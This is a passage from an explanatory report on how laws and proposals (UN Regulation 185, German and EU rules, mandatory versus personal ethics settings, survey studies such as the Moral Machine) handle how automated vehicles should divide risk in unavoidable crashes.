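On 24 June 2026 that forum adopted two parallel texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places that approve vehicles before sale, such as the EU, Japan and South Korea. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 covers the United States, China and Canada, among others. UN Regulations bind the countries that apply them, while each country has to write Global Technical Regulations into its own law (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). A government that cannot do so should notify the forum and give its reasons, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The United States voted in favour.

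UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but Regulation No. 185 will take longer because the United Nations has given governments until the end of January 2027 to object.

The January draft's central principle is that an ADS may pose no unreasonable risk and must drive at least as safely as "a competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Sandhu and colleagues list the main requirements under this principle. The ADS must avoid collisions with safety-relevant objects, obey traffic law and carry out safe fallback manoeuvres. Its software may not keep learning on the road in ways that change how it drives. Manufacturers must report critical events and submit safety data every year.

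Neither this list nor NHTSA's outline of the draft mentions a rule for dividing harm in an unavoidable collision or a ban on using personal characteristics. A summary can easily omit a short clause, but crash dilemmas are also absent from GlobalAutoRegs' description of the drafters' plans for the next phase, which runs to 2029. The planned topics include remote assistance, emergency vehicles with priority, external displays and systems in which a single neural network does all the driving. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) schedules the accompanying guidance for discussion in November 2026 and a possible vote in March 2027.

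Examiners may struggle even with existing requirements. In September 2026 Britain pointed out that Regulation No. 185 has no provisions for assessing some of its requirements. Japan raised a separate concern that examiners may be unable to reproduce the decisions of systems that use a single neural network. Both problems would also affect a rule on how to divide harm in a crash.

The drafters did discuss whose safety counts once. In May 2026 Sentient Futures, a non-profit concerned with the effect of new technology on animals, proposed that the definition of "other road user" should include animals. According to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the experts noted that the draft already lists animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Some asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects. The experts postponed the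 question until July.

The question matters because if the definition covered a dog as well as a child, any duty to protect other road users would apply to both, and another clause would have to rank them. German and EU law rank them explicitly by giving human life the highest priority.

### Driving so that dilemmas don't arise

In *Disarming the Trolley Problem* (2016), the Swedish paper that the NTC relied on, Johansson and Nilsson distinguish between what a vehicle can do at a given moment, such as how hard it can brake on a wet road, and the tactical choices it makes, such as whether to overtake. Before each manoeuvre, the ADS should check whether it could cope with the unexpected, and slow down or not attempt the manoeuvre if it could not. A less capable vehicle therefore has to drive more cautiously than a highly capable one, which can drive normally.

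They draw on the safety standard ISO 26262, under which engineers rate hazards partly by how often they occur and need no specific safeguard against those that are sufficiently improbable. They argue that an automated driving system drives safely if its tactical choices account for every hazardous event, so nobody needs to program a choice of victim. They hold human drivers to the same standard, reasoning that a motorist who hits a child cannot blame the child for appearing, because a good driver expects children to appear.

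A calculation for a street like the one in Santa Monica shows how slowly cars would have to drive. If a child could emerge 3 metres ahead of a car, the brakes start to act after 0.3 seconds, and the car then slows by 6 metres per second squared, it can stop in time only if it is travelling at about 10 mph or less. From 17 mph, the speed of the Waymo Jaguar, it needs about 7 metres to stop. Driving that slowly past a queue of cars outside a school during the morning drop-off seems reasonable. If every car in a city did so past every row of parked vehicles, pedestrians would be much safer, but most people would probably not accept it.

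Slowing down also does little to protect against dangers that others create. In Goodall's bridge case, the bus veers into the car's lane no matter how carefully the car drives. Rafiee and colleagues doubt that engineers can identify every hazard in advance. They add that a vehicle limited to what it could handle in the worst case would sometimes have to stop for no apparent reason, and unpredictable stops are also dangerous.

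In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then owned by General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software misidentified the type of collision and then pulled over, as it would after a minor crash, dragging her about 20 feet. This wasn't a dilemma, since staying put was better for everyone, but it shows that a usually sensible default such as "reach a safe stop" can cause serious harm when the software doesn't detect where people are.

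Johansson and Nilsson are right that prevention should come first, and the German Ethics Commission agreed. But their method still requires someone to decide how much delay passengers should accept to lower a stranger's risk. Passing parked vehicles at 10 mph instead of 17 mph, for example, lowers that risk but makes the trip slower.

### How rare is too rare?

De Freitas, Anthony and colleagues (2020), in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, go further and argue that such scenarios are too contrived to guide engineering or policy. They argue that a genuine dilemma is very unlikely to occur, and that the vehicle would then have to recognise it despite uncertain sensors and predictions. The vehicle would also need enough control to carry out a choice, but one that can still steer accurately enough to choose which of two people to hit can often miss both.

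Their point about recognition is especially strong, as an invented example shows. Suppose that one emergency in 10,000 is a true dilemma, and that a detector catches every dilemma but raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of other emergencies. In a million emergencies, it would correctly identify 100 dilemmas and raise 9,999 false alarms. If a car switched into a special dilemma mode at each alarm, about 99 per cent of those switches would give up an escape that existed. Requiring such a mode could easily cause more deaths than it prevented.

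Rarity alone is a weaker reason to ignore crash dilemmas. If they occurred once every billion miles, someone who drives 13,000 miles a year would expect to meet one in about 77,000 years, which an engineer might reasonably call negligible. But Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, so their roads would produce over 3,000 dilemmas annually. A regulator whose rule covers the whole fleet therefore has less excuse than an individual driver for ignoring the risk.

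Nobody knows how often automated vehicles face crash dilemmas. From June to December 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems, some of them minor. Companies report details such as the vehicle's speed and any injuries, but they don't have to report which other paths the planner considered. The data would therefore show a minor collision whether a car scraped a van to avoid a cyclist or because it misjudged the gap.

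Fleet data support the case for prevention. Researchers at Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They found 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists. No plausible rule for choosing between victims could come close to saving as many people. The gap between pedestrians and cyclists may be due to chance, because there were so few crashes. If it persisted, one group would be gaining more than the other, but no one could tell from the data whether that was intended.

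### Risk on an ordinary trip

Critics of the rarity argument reply that a vehicle distributes risk all the time, even if it never meets a dilemma. For example, if a car overtaking a cyclist on a narrow road moves half a metre towards the centre line, the cyclist is safer and the people in oncoming cars are slightly less safe.

| Serious injuries per billion passes | Cyclists | People in oncoming cars | Total, equal weights | Total, car occupants counted triple |
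|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep close to the cyclist | 30 | 10 | 40 | 60 |
| Move half a metre over | 20 | 15 | 35 | 65 |

A planner with equal weights moves away from the cyclist, while one that gives car occupants triple weight stays close. The difference is too small to notice on any single trip, but across a billion passes the choice of weight determines whether ten more cyclists or five more car occupants are seriously injured. No vehicle has to recognise a dilemma or pick a victim, so the obstacles that De Freitas and colleagues describe don't apply.

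A real example is the crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The NTSB found in 2019 that Uber had programmed the system to delay emergency braking for one second after it detected a hazard, because the company was worried about false alarms. Needless hard braking can hurt passengers and cause rear-end collisions. The delay reduced those risks but increased the risk to anyone in front of the vehicle. Uber employed a safety operator to intervene when the system did not, but she was not watching the road.

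De Freitas and colleagues could accept all of this, because they object to basing policy on contrived emergencies, not to managing risk. Together, the arguments count against a special rule for dilemmas but support some rule, or at least some disclosure, about the weights that apply on every trip. The NTC went further, citing the expected rarity of dilemmas as a reason to leave out ethics altogether.

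### What would a careful driver do?

The human-driver standard is supposed to cover what these regimes leave unspecified, and on an ordinary trip it can. Careful drivers slow down near schools and give cyclists room, for example. British courts have long applied a similar standard. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, motorists are guilty of careless driving if their driving falls below the standard of a competent and careful driver, and of dangerous driving if it falls far below that standard and such a driver would see the danger. A court applies this test to one person after the event, usually for conduct that careful drivers would agree about, such as reading a phone at the wheel.

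The UN drafters have left manufacturers to translate the idea of a careful driver into engineering terms. According to a summary of UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the careful driver is a "general concept", and manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply it, allowing for differences between countries. They may compare the ADS with a model driver, compare its behaviour with a description of careful driving, or combine approaches. Under the proposed guidance, no single approach is presumed to be better.

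UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, specifies a model driver that takes 0.4 seconds to recognise that another car is cutting in and a further 0.75 seconds to start braking. The model driver then brakes hard and never steers. Waymo similarly used its own model to estimate that an attentive human would have hit the girl in Santa Monica at 14 mph. Comparing an ADS with such a model gives good evidence that the ADS reacts quickly. But it could not establish whether the Jaguar should have swerved towards the crossing guard if braking alone would have killed the girl. Someone would first have to decide how a careful driver weighs the risks to the girl and the guard. A manufacturer that relies on a model that only brakes has in effect chosen to keep the car in its lane, even if nobody there discussed it.

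Crash statistics for human drivers reflect thousands of real emergencies, but a manufacturer can match the total with many different ethics settings. The European expert group would have partly solved this problem by requiring that no category of road user become worse off, a condition the British Act does not contain.

Careful drivers have no settled response to the case of the child and the motorcyclist. Most would probably brake on reflex, but a few might check the mirror and brake less. A court seems very unlikely to call either response careless. If so, the standard permits a manufacturer to program either one. Copying what people most often do could favor the car's occupants, because a frightened driver may swerve to save himself. A car that did the same could break the European rule against giving people outside the car lower priority than its occupants.

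A fleet of cars that perfectly copied one careful driver would still change who gets hurt. Suppose that 700 out of 1,000 careful drivers would brake hard, leaving the motorcyclist with most of the risk, and 300 would brake gently, leaving the child with most of it. A fleet running software that copies one of the 700 would brake hard all 1,000 times. Each car would do what a careful driver might do, but motorcyclists would now bear a risk that they used to share with children. The British government might notice this shift, because the 2024 Act requires it to monitor how authorised vehicles perform and to report every year. But it would have to break down injuries by type of road user, which the Act doesn't require.

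## Should the law impose one ethics setting or let owners choose?

A manufacturer that programs its whole fleet to brake hard, whatever is following behind, decides for every customer and everybody near their cars. Lawmakers could take that decision away from the manufacturer by imposing a mandatory ethics setting, the same one in every vehicle, or by letting each owner choose a personal ethics setting. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller made the best-known case for a mandatory setting in 2017. They argued that owners who are free to protect themselves will endanger one another more than if none of them had the choice.

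### The owners' dilemma

Gogoll and Müller compare choosing an ethics setting to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but everyone does worse if they all act selfishly than if none do.

Pan (2022), in *Autonomous cars*, summarises the small model behind the argument. Three people travel in two cars, and each person is equally likely to be in either car. Suppose two share a car, the third rides alone, and a crash will kill everyone in one of the cars. If both cars minimise total harm, the person riding alone dies. If each car protects its own occupants, the pair are as likely to die as the lone traveller, so the average is 1.5 deaths. Someone who doesn't know where she will sit has a one-in-three chance of dying if the cars minimise harm and a one-in-two chance if they protect their occupants.

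Everyone in the model therefore has a reason to want a common rule, but also a temptation to break it. The following example uses two owners, Anna and Ben, and invented risks. A car that minimises harm exposes its owner to a yearly risk of death of 1 in a million, because it will sometimes sacrifice its owner to save a larger group. A car that protects its owner removes that risk but adds 2 in a million to the other owner's, because it will hit several people to save one. The table gives each owner's yearly risk of dying in a crash dilemma, in chances per million.

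| | Ben's car minimises harm | Ben's car protects Ben |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna's car minimises harm** | Anna 1, Ben 1 | Anna 3, Ben 0 |
| **Anna's car protects Anna** | Anna 0, Ben 3 | Anna 2, Ben 2 |

Whatever Ben does, Anna lowers her own risk by 1 if she chooses protection. Ben can reason the same way, and if both choose protection, each faces a risk of 2 instead of the 1 they would face if neither did. The temptation is no weaker with millions of owners, because Anna still gets the full benefit of protecting herself, while the danger she creates is spread thinly over strangers who will never know her setting.

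Gogoll and Müller argue, as Bracanović reports in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, that some owners would begin with a self-sacrificing setting out of principle but would switch once they saw selfish owners taking advantage of them. They conclude that the government must impose an industry standard that binds manufacturers directly. They summarise the standard in one maxim: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

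No engineer could implement Gogoll and Müller's proposal, because they do not specify how to weigh one life against another, or even whether "all people affected" includes pedestrians or only people in vehicles. Their argument supports having a common rule much better than it supports any particular one.

### When people don't share the risk equally

The argument also needs some premises about the world:

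- People are about equally likely to be inside a car that has to choose and in the path of one.
- The harm they risk in the two positions is comparable.
- The government can make everybody comply.

People who don't fit the equal-exposure premise are easy to find. We can scale Anna's risks from the table for two of them, a father who never rides in an autonomous vehicle and walks his children to school every day, and a sales representative who spends her working life alone in an autonomous vehicle.

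| Person | Exposure alone in a car (Anna = 1) | Exposure in a group in a car's path (Anna = 1) | Risk if all cars minimise harm | Risk if all cars protect occupants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Father who never rides | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Sales representative | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |

The mandatory setting triples the sales representative's risk compared with a world where every car protects its own occupants, so accepting it is not in her own interest.

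The father gains more than anyone, but he isn't a party to the bargain. Anna and Ben each give up a protective setting in exchange for the other doing so, and he has none to give up. If a mandate were justified only by its benefit to those who accept it, owners could agree on a rule that ignored him. Justifying a rule that protects him requires a different argument, that owners may not put their own safety ahead of the safety of people who never chose to take part. This seems a stronger basis for a mandate than the prisoner's dilemma, and it doesn't depend on everyone's travelling habits averaging out.

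Even then, the maxim doesn't protect him when he walks home alone. If a car carrying four people must hit either him or a wall, and hitting the wall would kill all four, the car will hit him whether it is set to minimise harm or to protect its passengers. Gogoll and Müller noticed that their rule might encourage people to share cars to make themselves less likely targets. They thought it highly unlikely that people would pay others to ride with them for safety.

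The premise that occupants and pedestrians face comparable harm is false, but this mostly helps the case for a mandatory setting. Occupants have seat belts and airbags, so hitting a wall at city speed may carry a small risk of death for them, while the alternative is nearly certain death for a pedestrian. A rule that minimises expected harm would then usually require owners to accept only a small extra risk. But the owner of a heavy SUV, who has less to fear from other cars set to protect their own occupants, still benefits less from the rule than the owner of a small hatchback.

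Enforcement is the hardest premise to satisfy, because even under a mandate Anna can lower her risk by installing modified software, and an inspector might not notice. Robotaxi fleets are easier to police, since the operator controls the software and passengers can't change it.

The prisoner's dilemma argument also assumes that all road users want the same thing, to stay alive. An owner who would rather die than kill a child isn't in a prisoner's dilemma. Yoo and Slavkovik instead model encounters between autonomous vehicles and pedestrians as a Bayesian game, in which the players are uncertain about one another, to study what happens when the participants' moral values conflict.

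EU and German rules already prohibit self-protective settings, at least on paper, by requiring that people outside the vehicle not rank below its occupants. Manufacturers may still favour outsiders, but few buyers would pay extra for a car that gives their safety less weight than a stranger's, so competition would probably lead every manufacturer to weight the two equally. The legal minimum would then work much like a mandatory setting for conflicts between occupants and outsiders.

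### The ethical knob

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, propose letting the passenger choose, using a control with three positions. In altruistic mode the car always sacrifices its passengers to save others, in egoistic mode it always saves its passengers, and in impartial mode it gives every life equal importance. The passenger could change the position from trip to trip, for instance when a child is on board.

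Real emergencies involve probabilities, so they also describe a knob that turns continuously. The passenger chooses a number *x* between 0 and 1 as the weight of the passenger's life, and the life of someone outside gets the weight 1 − *x*. If swerving endangers only the passenger and going straight endangers only the outsider, the car compares

$$x \cdot p_{\text{passenger}} \quad\text{with}\quad (1-x) \cdot p_{\text{outsider}}$$

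where each *p* is that person's probability of dying on the path in question. It takes the path with the lower score. The table follows their worked examples.

| Passenger's weight *x* | Passenger's risk if the car swerves | Outsider's risk if it goes straight | Score for swerving | Score for going straight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 70% | 0.25 | 0.35 | Swerves |
| 0.6 | 50% | 70% | 0.30 | 0.28 | Goes straight |
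| 0.6 | 50% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.36 | Swerves |
| 0.95 | 10% | 100% | 0.095 | 0.05 | Goes straight |

A modest preference for oneself changes the outcome only in close cases, as the second and third rows show. With an extreme preference, shown in the bottom row, the car kills a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 10 per cent risk. Contissa and co-authors doubt that the law would accept this, and they leave it to each legal system to set a limit on selfishness. They also expect insurers to charge selfish passengers more.

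So even the knob's inventors want the law to fix part of the setting. In the EU the limit would presumably be *x* = 0.5, because any higher value would give outsiders less weight than occupants. That would leave only the settings from impartial to altruistic legal. The fully altruistic setting is also a problem, because a car with four passengers would kill all of them to save one pedestrian.

The knob also has no effect when the passenger is safe. If the car must hit either several pedestrians or one passer-by, Contissa and colleagues think it should minimise deaths. A human driver who stays on course might claim to have let people die rather than killed them, but they argue that nobody who sets the car's behaviour in advance can make that claim. German law leaves the choice between three people and one open, whereas this proposal for personal settings includes a mandatory rule for it.

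It is also unclear what an impartial rule would be. Suppose that going straight gives one pedestrian a 90 per cent risk of death, while swerving gives each of three passers-by a 60 per cent risk. A car that minimises expected deaths goes straight, for 0.9 deaths instead of 1.8. The philosopher Derek Leben has proposed a rule, inspired by John Rawls's theory of justice, that protects whoever would be worst off. A car following this rule swerves, because the highest risk anyone faces is then 60 per cent instead of 90. Contissa and colleagues find this counterintuitive, since someone equally likely to be any of the four people would face a 45 per cent risk of death if the car swerved, compared with 22.5 per cent if it went straight.

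### Whose life, whose decision?

In Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014), the philosopher Jason Millar made the moral argument for letting users choose. In his example, a car is approaching a narrow tunnel on a mountain road when a child falls in front of the entrance. The car can hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Millar regards this as an end-of-life decision for the passenger. Doctors may not force chemotherapy or resuscitation on patients who refuse it, and he thinks engineers have no more authority to make the passenger's decision.

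Millar developed the idea in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015), using the example of a passenger called Steve. A car that follows Google's programming acts as a moral proxy for Google, carrying out Google's moral decision on Steve's behalf. Steve might think he ought to risk his life for a child. Millar considers it paternalistic to leave him out of the decision, even if the programming matches his wishes. He accepts that designers can't ask about every possible crash, and suggests that they ask only about choices serious enough to require consent, as doctors do.

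The comparison with medicine fits only one of Steve's options. If he tells the car to hit the wall, he risks his own life, as a patient does by refusing treatment. If he tells it to continue, he is deciding about the child, who has no say, and doctors don't let one patient consent for another. Autonomy therefore supports a right to sacrifice oneself, which is roughly what European law leaves owners free to choose.

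Some of Millar's own examples would still conflict with German law. He imagines a very old driver who would always sacrifice herself for a child. To follow that instruction, a car would have to treat children differently from adults, which the German ban on using personal characteristics would probably prevent when lives are at stake. She could ask the car to sacrifice her for anyone, but not only for children. He also mentions an animal lover who would hit a wall to avoid a deer, but German law gives human life the highest priority.

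Letting passengers choose poses practical problems in robotaxis. Strangers sharing a ride may want different settings, and few people would think hard about their own death before a short trip.

Lin (2014), in *Here's a Terrible Idea*, thinks adjustable settings are a mistake. His hypothetical options include cars that save insured drivers over uninsured ones, children over the elderly, or rich people over poor ones. A manufacturer that offered such options would be helping its customers discriminate, and victims could blame it. Regulators could avoid this by limiting the options, as the ethical knob does by distinguishing only between occupants and outsiders. But Lin is also troubled by owners who value their own lives above those of 5 or 100 strangers. Protecting one person in an unavoidable crash means targeting another, he argues, and an owner who chose the setting beforehand can't claim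 to have acted in panic.

Lin cites a poll in which 44 per cent of respondents wanted a personal setting and 12 per cent wanted manufacturers to decide. In the same poll, 64 per cent said they would let a child die to save themselves. If owners chose their settings the same way, most cars in Millar's tunnel would hit the child.

### Leaving it to manufacturers

Most governments have left the choice to manufacturers by default, an option that only 12 per cent wanted. It has some advantages. Manufacturers know what their sensors can distinguish and can correct a bad setting with a software update, and no official has to decide who should die in a crash.

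The main worry is that competition between carmakers could shift risk onto pedestrians. Bracanović quotes an example from Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan in which two companies sell cars that both prevent 80 of every 100 deaths. The remaining 20 deaths are 10 passengers and 10 pedestrians with one company's cars, but 2 passengers and 18 pedestrians with the other's. The three researchers expect buyers to flock to the second company until pedestrians face an unacceptably unfair share of the risk. Contissa and colleagues make the same prediction, since passengers choose which car to buy or rent.

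This requires buyers to know how each car divides the risk, which they currently have no way to find out. A company could advertise that its cars put passengers first, but Mercedes quickly disowned a remark to that effect by its safety manager. The pressure is probably also weaker for robotaxis, because the operator buys the vehicles, has to answer for pedestrian as well as passenger deaths, and competes largely on price and waiting time. Keeping the settings secret isn't much of a safeguard, though, because a manufacturer that quietly favours passengers will still have better passenger safety figures to show buyers.

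In The Hastings Center's *Imperfect Solutions to Driverless Car Dilemmas*, the ethicist Wendell Wallach saw a case for favouring passengers. He pointed out that people who fear their car might sacrifice them will keep driving themselves, and human error plays a part in most crashes. A car that protects its occupants in a once-in-a-trillion-mile emergency could therefore save more lives overall than one that minimises deaths in that emergency. He thought there was no morally correct answer and wanted a body of representative stakeholders to recommend a norm, but he wasn't sure every manufacturer should have to follow it.

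### Can a car have no ethics setting?

Bracanović rejects both mandatory and personal settings. He wants cars to have no rule for choosing one human life over another. He argues that personal settings would mostly be selfish, and that a mandatory setting would take a life-and-death decision away from the individual and use some people merely as means to save others.

Bracanović also raises an objection that even utilitarians, who care about total welfare, should accept. He uses a case much like Thomson's surgeon, who could save five patients with one healthy man's organs. Most utilitarians would forbid the operation because people would become afraid of hospitals. Bracanović thinks a mandatory setting would spread similar fear, since anybody could die for crossing a street when others outnumbered them.

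The comparison fits a car that swerves onto the pavement and hits someone who was safe until it turned, but it fits much less well when the car must hit one of two people already in the road. Bracanović also says he isn't trying to answer the empirical question of how people would feel. But the utilitarian objection depends on the fear, and people already cross streets full of human drivers without much dread. He concedes that a mandatory setting would save more lives than either alternative.

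But always braking in its lane is still an ethics setting for a car, and a law that required every manufacturer to build cars this way would impose a single setting. Such a rule would at least be easy to test.

### What people approve of and what they would buy

Since philosophers disagree, governments might ask the public. In 2016 Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan published six online surveys of 1,928 Americans about cars that could save pedestrians by killing their own passenger. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reprints the study with notes for students.

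| Participants | What the researchers asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 451 | Should the car sacrifice its passenger? (1 to 100 pedestrians at stake) | 23% approved when it would save one pedestrian; approval rose with the number |
| 259 | How likely are you to buy the car, imagining a relative on board? | Median of 19 out of 100 if it minimises deaths, 50 if it protects passengers |
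| 267 | Divide 100 points among several algorithms | One that kills its passenger to save ten got a median of 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for one's own |
| 376 | Should the law enforce the sacrifice? | Average agreement below 50 out of 100 in every scenario |
| 393 | How likely are you to buy a car with and without such regulation? | Median of 59 without it, 21 with it |

The participants approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers, especially for other people to buy, and the researchers called this a social dilemma. This is what one would expect from Gogoll and Müller's argument. But the participants also disliked the idea of regulation to solve the problem. Bonnefon and his co-authors concluded that regulation might be necessary but could cost lives if it delayed the switch to safer cars.

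A rough calculation shows how large that harm could be. Suppose a country has 10,000 road deaths a year, autonomous vehicles would cut the number to 2,000, and a mandatory setting would save another 20 people a year. If the mandate delayed the switch by a month, about 670 more people would die, as many as the setting would save in 33 years. If dilemmas were rarer, the setting would save fewer people and take even longer to make up for the delay.

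The calculation depends on a delay, and the surveys are weak evidence for one. The drop from 59 to 21 is in how likely people said they were to buy, on a scale of 100, so it doesn't mean that nearly two-thirds of buyers would decide against buying. The participants were paid 25 cents each, didn't represent the American population, and were answering in 2015 about a product that almost none of them had used. The researchers warned that the attitudes might not last. Participants were also asked about regulation in its most alarming form, a law under which their own car might kill them. A rule that only forbids manufacturers to favour occupants, like the one the EU adopted in 2022, might provoke much less resistance.

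The scenarios also left out uncertainty, because each option meant certain death for somebody. Krügel, of the Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt, used an interactive graphic to ask a representative sample of Germans how an autonomous vehicle should position itself in traffic when each position divides risk differently. Participants were willing to take some risk themselves to benefit other road users. This suggests that the social dilemma may be milder when people face a slightly higher risk instead of certain death.

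### Forty million decisions

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) is the largest study of public preferences. Visitors to a website saw pairs of crash outcomes and chose which one the car should bring about. The characters in these outcomes differed in number, age, sex, fitness and social status, among other things, and some were animals. The site collected 40 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories.

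*The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) reports that the strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. It also divides countries into three clusters by their preferences. The preference for the young, for example, was much weaker in a cluster made up largely of Asian countries. The differences between countries correlated with their institutions and culture. Governments that followed their own publics could therefore choose different settings from their neighbours, and cars would then have to change settings at the border.

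The preference for the young conflicts with the German ban on using personal characteristics. A member of the German Ethics Commission, commenting in Science Media Center's *Welcher Ethik sollten autonome Autos folgen?*, said that the constitution rules out discriminatory legislation and that the judgment on hijacked aircraft would also bind lawmakers in traffic dilemmas. On this view, the size of a majority doesn't matter, because constitutional rights exist partly to protect people from majorities. Edmond Awad, the study's lead author, told Inside Science that experts "don't have to cater to the public's interest", especially when they find its preferences problematic.

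It is also doubtful that the public holds these preferences as the website recorded them. Visitors chose to take part, so they weren't a representative sample of any country. TechRadar's *Self-driving cars should prioritise young lives, says new global study* noted that participants knew each character's age and status and who would certainly die, and that a real car could not or should not determine much of this.

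A more serious problem is that the website made people choose. A visitor who thought that age and sex shouldn't matter couldn't say so when shown an old man and a young woman. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray gave respondents that option in 2020. When people could say that the car should treat the two equally, most did so for features such as age, sex and status. The two results are compatible, since someone may want cars to ignore age and still pick the child if forced to pick. But legislators aren't forced to pick, because the law can require manufacturers to leave age out. The answers given with an equality option are the better guide to whether to do so.

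People's choices may also depend on the medium in which they are asked. In *How does the method change what we measure?*, Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues compared choices in virtual reality with answers to written surveys, because so many studies rely on forced choices modelled on the trolley problem. More recent work has been moving away from such cases. Pflanzer (2025) emphasises that moral decisions on the road often arise in mundane situations that need not involve a death, such as when someone is speeding or fails to give way.

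Surveys about ordinary traffic could also give engineers a numerical weight for comparing injuries to different road users. In the earlier overtaking example, moving away from the cyclist spared ten cyclists for every five car occupants it injured. Someone who tells the car to move over values an occupant's injury at no more than twice a cyclist's. If researchers repeated the question with different numbers, they could narrow the range to an approximate weight. The forty million verdicts about crashes in which death was certain give only an order of preference. A government would still have to check the weight against its constitution and decide whether cyclists' answers should count for more than those of people who never cycle.

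## Can the existing rules be programmed as written?

German and EU law set no numerical weight for dividing risk in crash dilemmas, although surveys could give lawmakers one. Engineers have to work with the existing wording. They can program some of it almost as written, but other parts can justify opposite manoeuvres.

### Three paths and five rules

Suppose an autonomous vehicle carrying two people rounds a bend and there are three pedestrians in its lane. It can brake and stay in the lane, swerve onto the pavement where a bystander is standing, or steer into a wall. The table uses invented probabilities and treats each person's survival as independent of the others'.

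| Manoeuvre | People at risk | Each person's chance of death | Expected deaths | Chance that anyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 3 pedestrians | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.875 |
| Swerve onto the pavement | 1 bystander | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Steer into the wall | 2 occupants | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 |

A car that minimises expected deaths hits the bystander. If its designers add the German Ethics Commission's rule against sacrificing non-involved parties, and count only the bystander as non-involved, it hits the wall. If they also add the commission's view that occupants have no duty to sacrifice themselves, the car can only brake, although braking has the most expected deaths. Derek Leben's rule, which minimises the highest risk any one person faces, also leads to braking. A car that minimises the chance of anyone dying hits the wall.

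An engineer could defend each of these five rules as a way to protect human life. Does the wording of the law rule any of them out?

### Turning clauses into weights

Most of the binding clauses fit a version of the formula that Goodall used for his bridge case:

$$\text{score}(X) = \sum_{i} w_i\,p_i(X)$$

Here *p_i(X)* is the probability that person *i* dies if the car takes path *X*, and *w_i* is the weight the software gives to that person's death.

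| Clause | Translation | What the engineer still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce harm (German Act); minimise risks (EU) | Choose the path with the lowest score | A unit of harm, and a reason to add risks up instead of limiting the highest one |
| Human life has the highest priority (both) | Compare risks to life first and property only in a tie | The smallest risk to life that counts |
| No weighting by personal characteristics (both) | *w* is the same at any age and for either sex | Whether *p* may depend on age |
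| People outside may not rank below occupants (both) | *w* for outsiders is at least as high as *w* for occupants | How much higher, if at all |
| Vulnerability should count (EU) | Raise *p* or *w* for people without protection | Which of the two, and by how much |

The clauses on personal characteristics and on people outside the vehicle are the easiest to program, because each limits a weight. But a car can obey both and still hit any of the people in the example. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021) describes the same difficulty with road rules in general, where the rules that are easiest to formalise are not enough to ensure compliance with the law as a whole.

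The remaining cases fall under the instruction to reduce harm or minimise risks, which is undefined. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, compared UN, EU, German and British texts and found that none defines safety or risk. The EU regulation does define "unreasonable risk", as an overall level of risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable conditions. Although the word "overall" suggests adding risks up, the definition compares one way of driving with another across many trips, so it doesn't specify how a car should compare hitting three pedestrians with hitting a wall.

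As a result, all three manoeuvres can satisfy the binding clauses:

- A manufacturer that adds up the risks with equal weights hits the bystander.
- A manufacturer that counts people outside 1.4 times as heavily as occupants, which EU law appears to allow, hits the wall, because the bystander's score rises from 0.9 to 1.26.
- A manufacturer that interprets "minimise risks" as keeping the highest individual risk low brakes.

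None of these designs uses age as a factor, sacrifices a life to save property, or gives outsiders less weight. The clauses therefore fail as a specification, which must give an answer for every case it covers.

Parts of the German decree have the opposite problem and rule out every path. Under one provision, in Nolte and colleagues' translation, operating a driverless vehicle must not "endanger the life and limb of persons". Another requires the authorities to revoke a permit if they cannot rule out such dangers. As a constraint, this sets everybody's *p* to zero, so no path in the example complies, and neither does ordinary driving. Yet the Act provides for situations in which danger to life is unavoidable, and another part of the decree allows the level of risk typical of local traffic.

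Nolte and colleagues find the decree's targets inconsistent too. An operating area can seemingly be approved if the vehicle poses no significant danger beyond the usual risk, but the test cases must be able to show that it is safer than human driving. They consider the EU and UN texts much more consistent, because both allow for some remaining risk from the start.

### When the car would have to break a traffic rule

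Driving onto the pavement normally breaks traffic law, and the European Commission's regulation requires an ADS to obey the traffic rules of the country where it operates. If that duty is absolute, the car may not swerve towards the bystander, and a planner that minimises expected deaths steers the car into the wall instead.

The regulation lists both the duty to obey traffic rules and the priority for human life in its part on normal driving. A separate part covers emergencies and requires the system to perform the driving task in them too. The priority for human life probably carries over, because the regulation includes it in that task. It is less clear that the duty to obey traffic rules also carries over.

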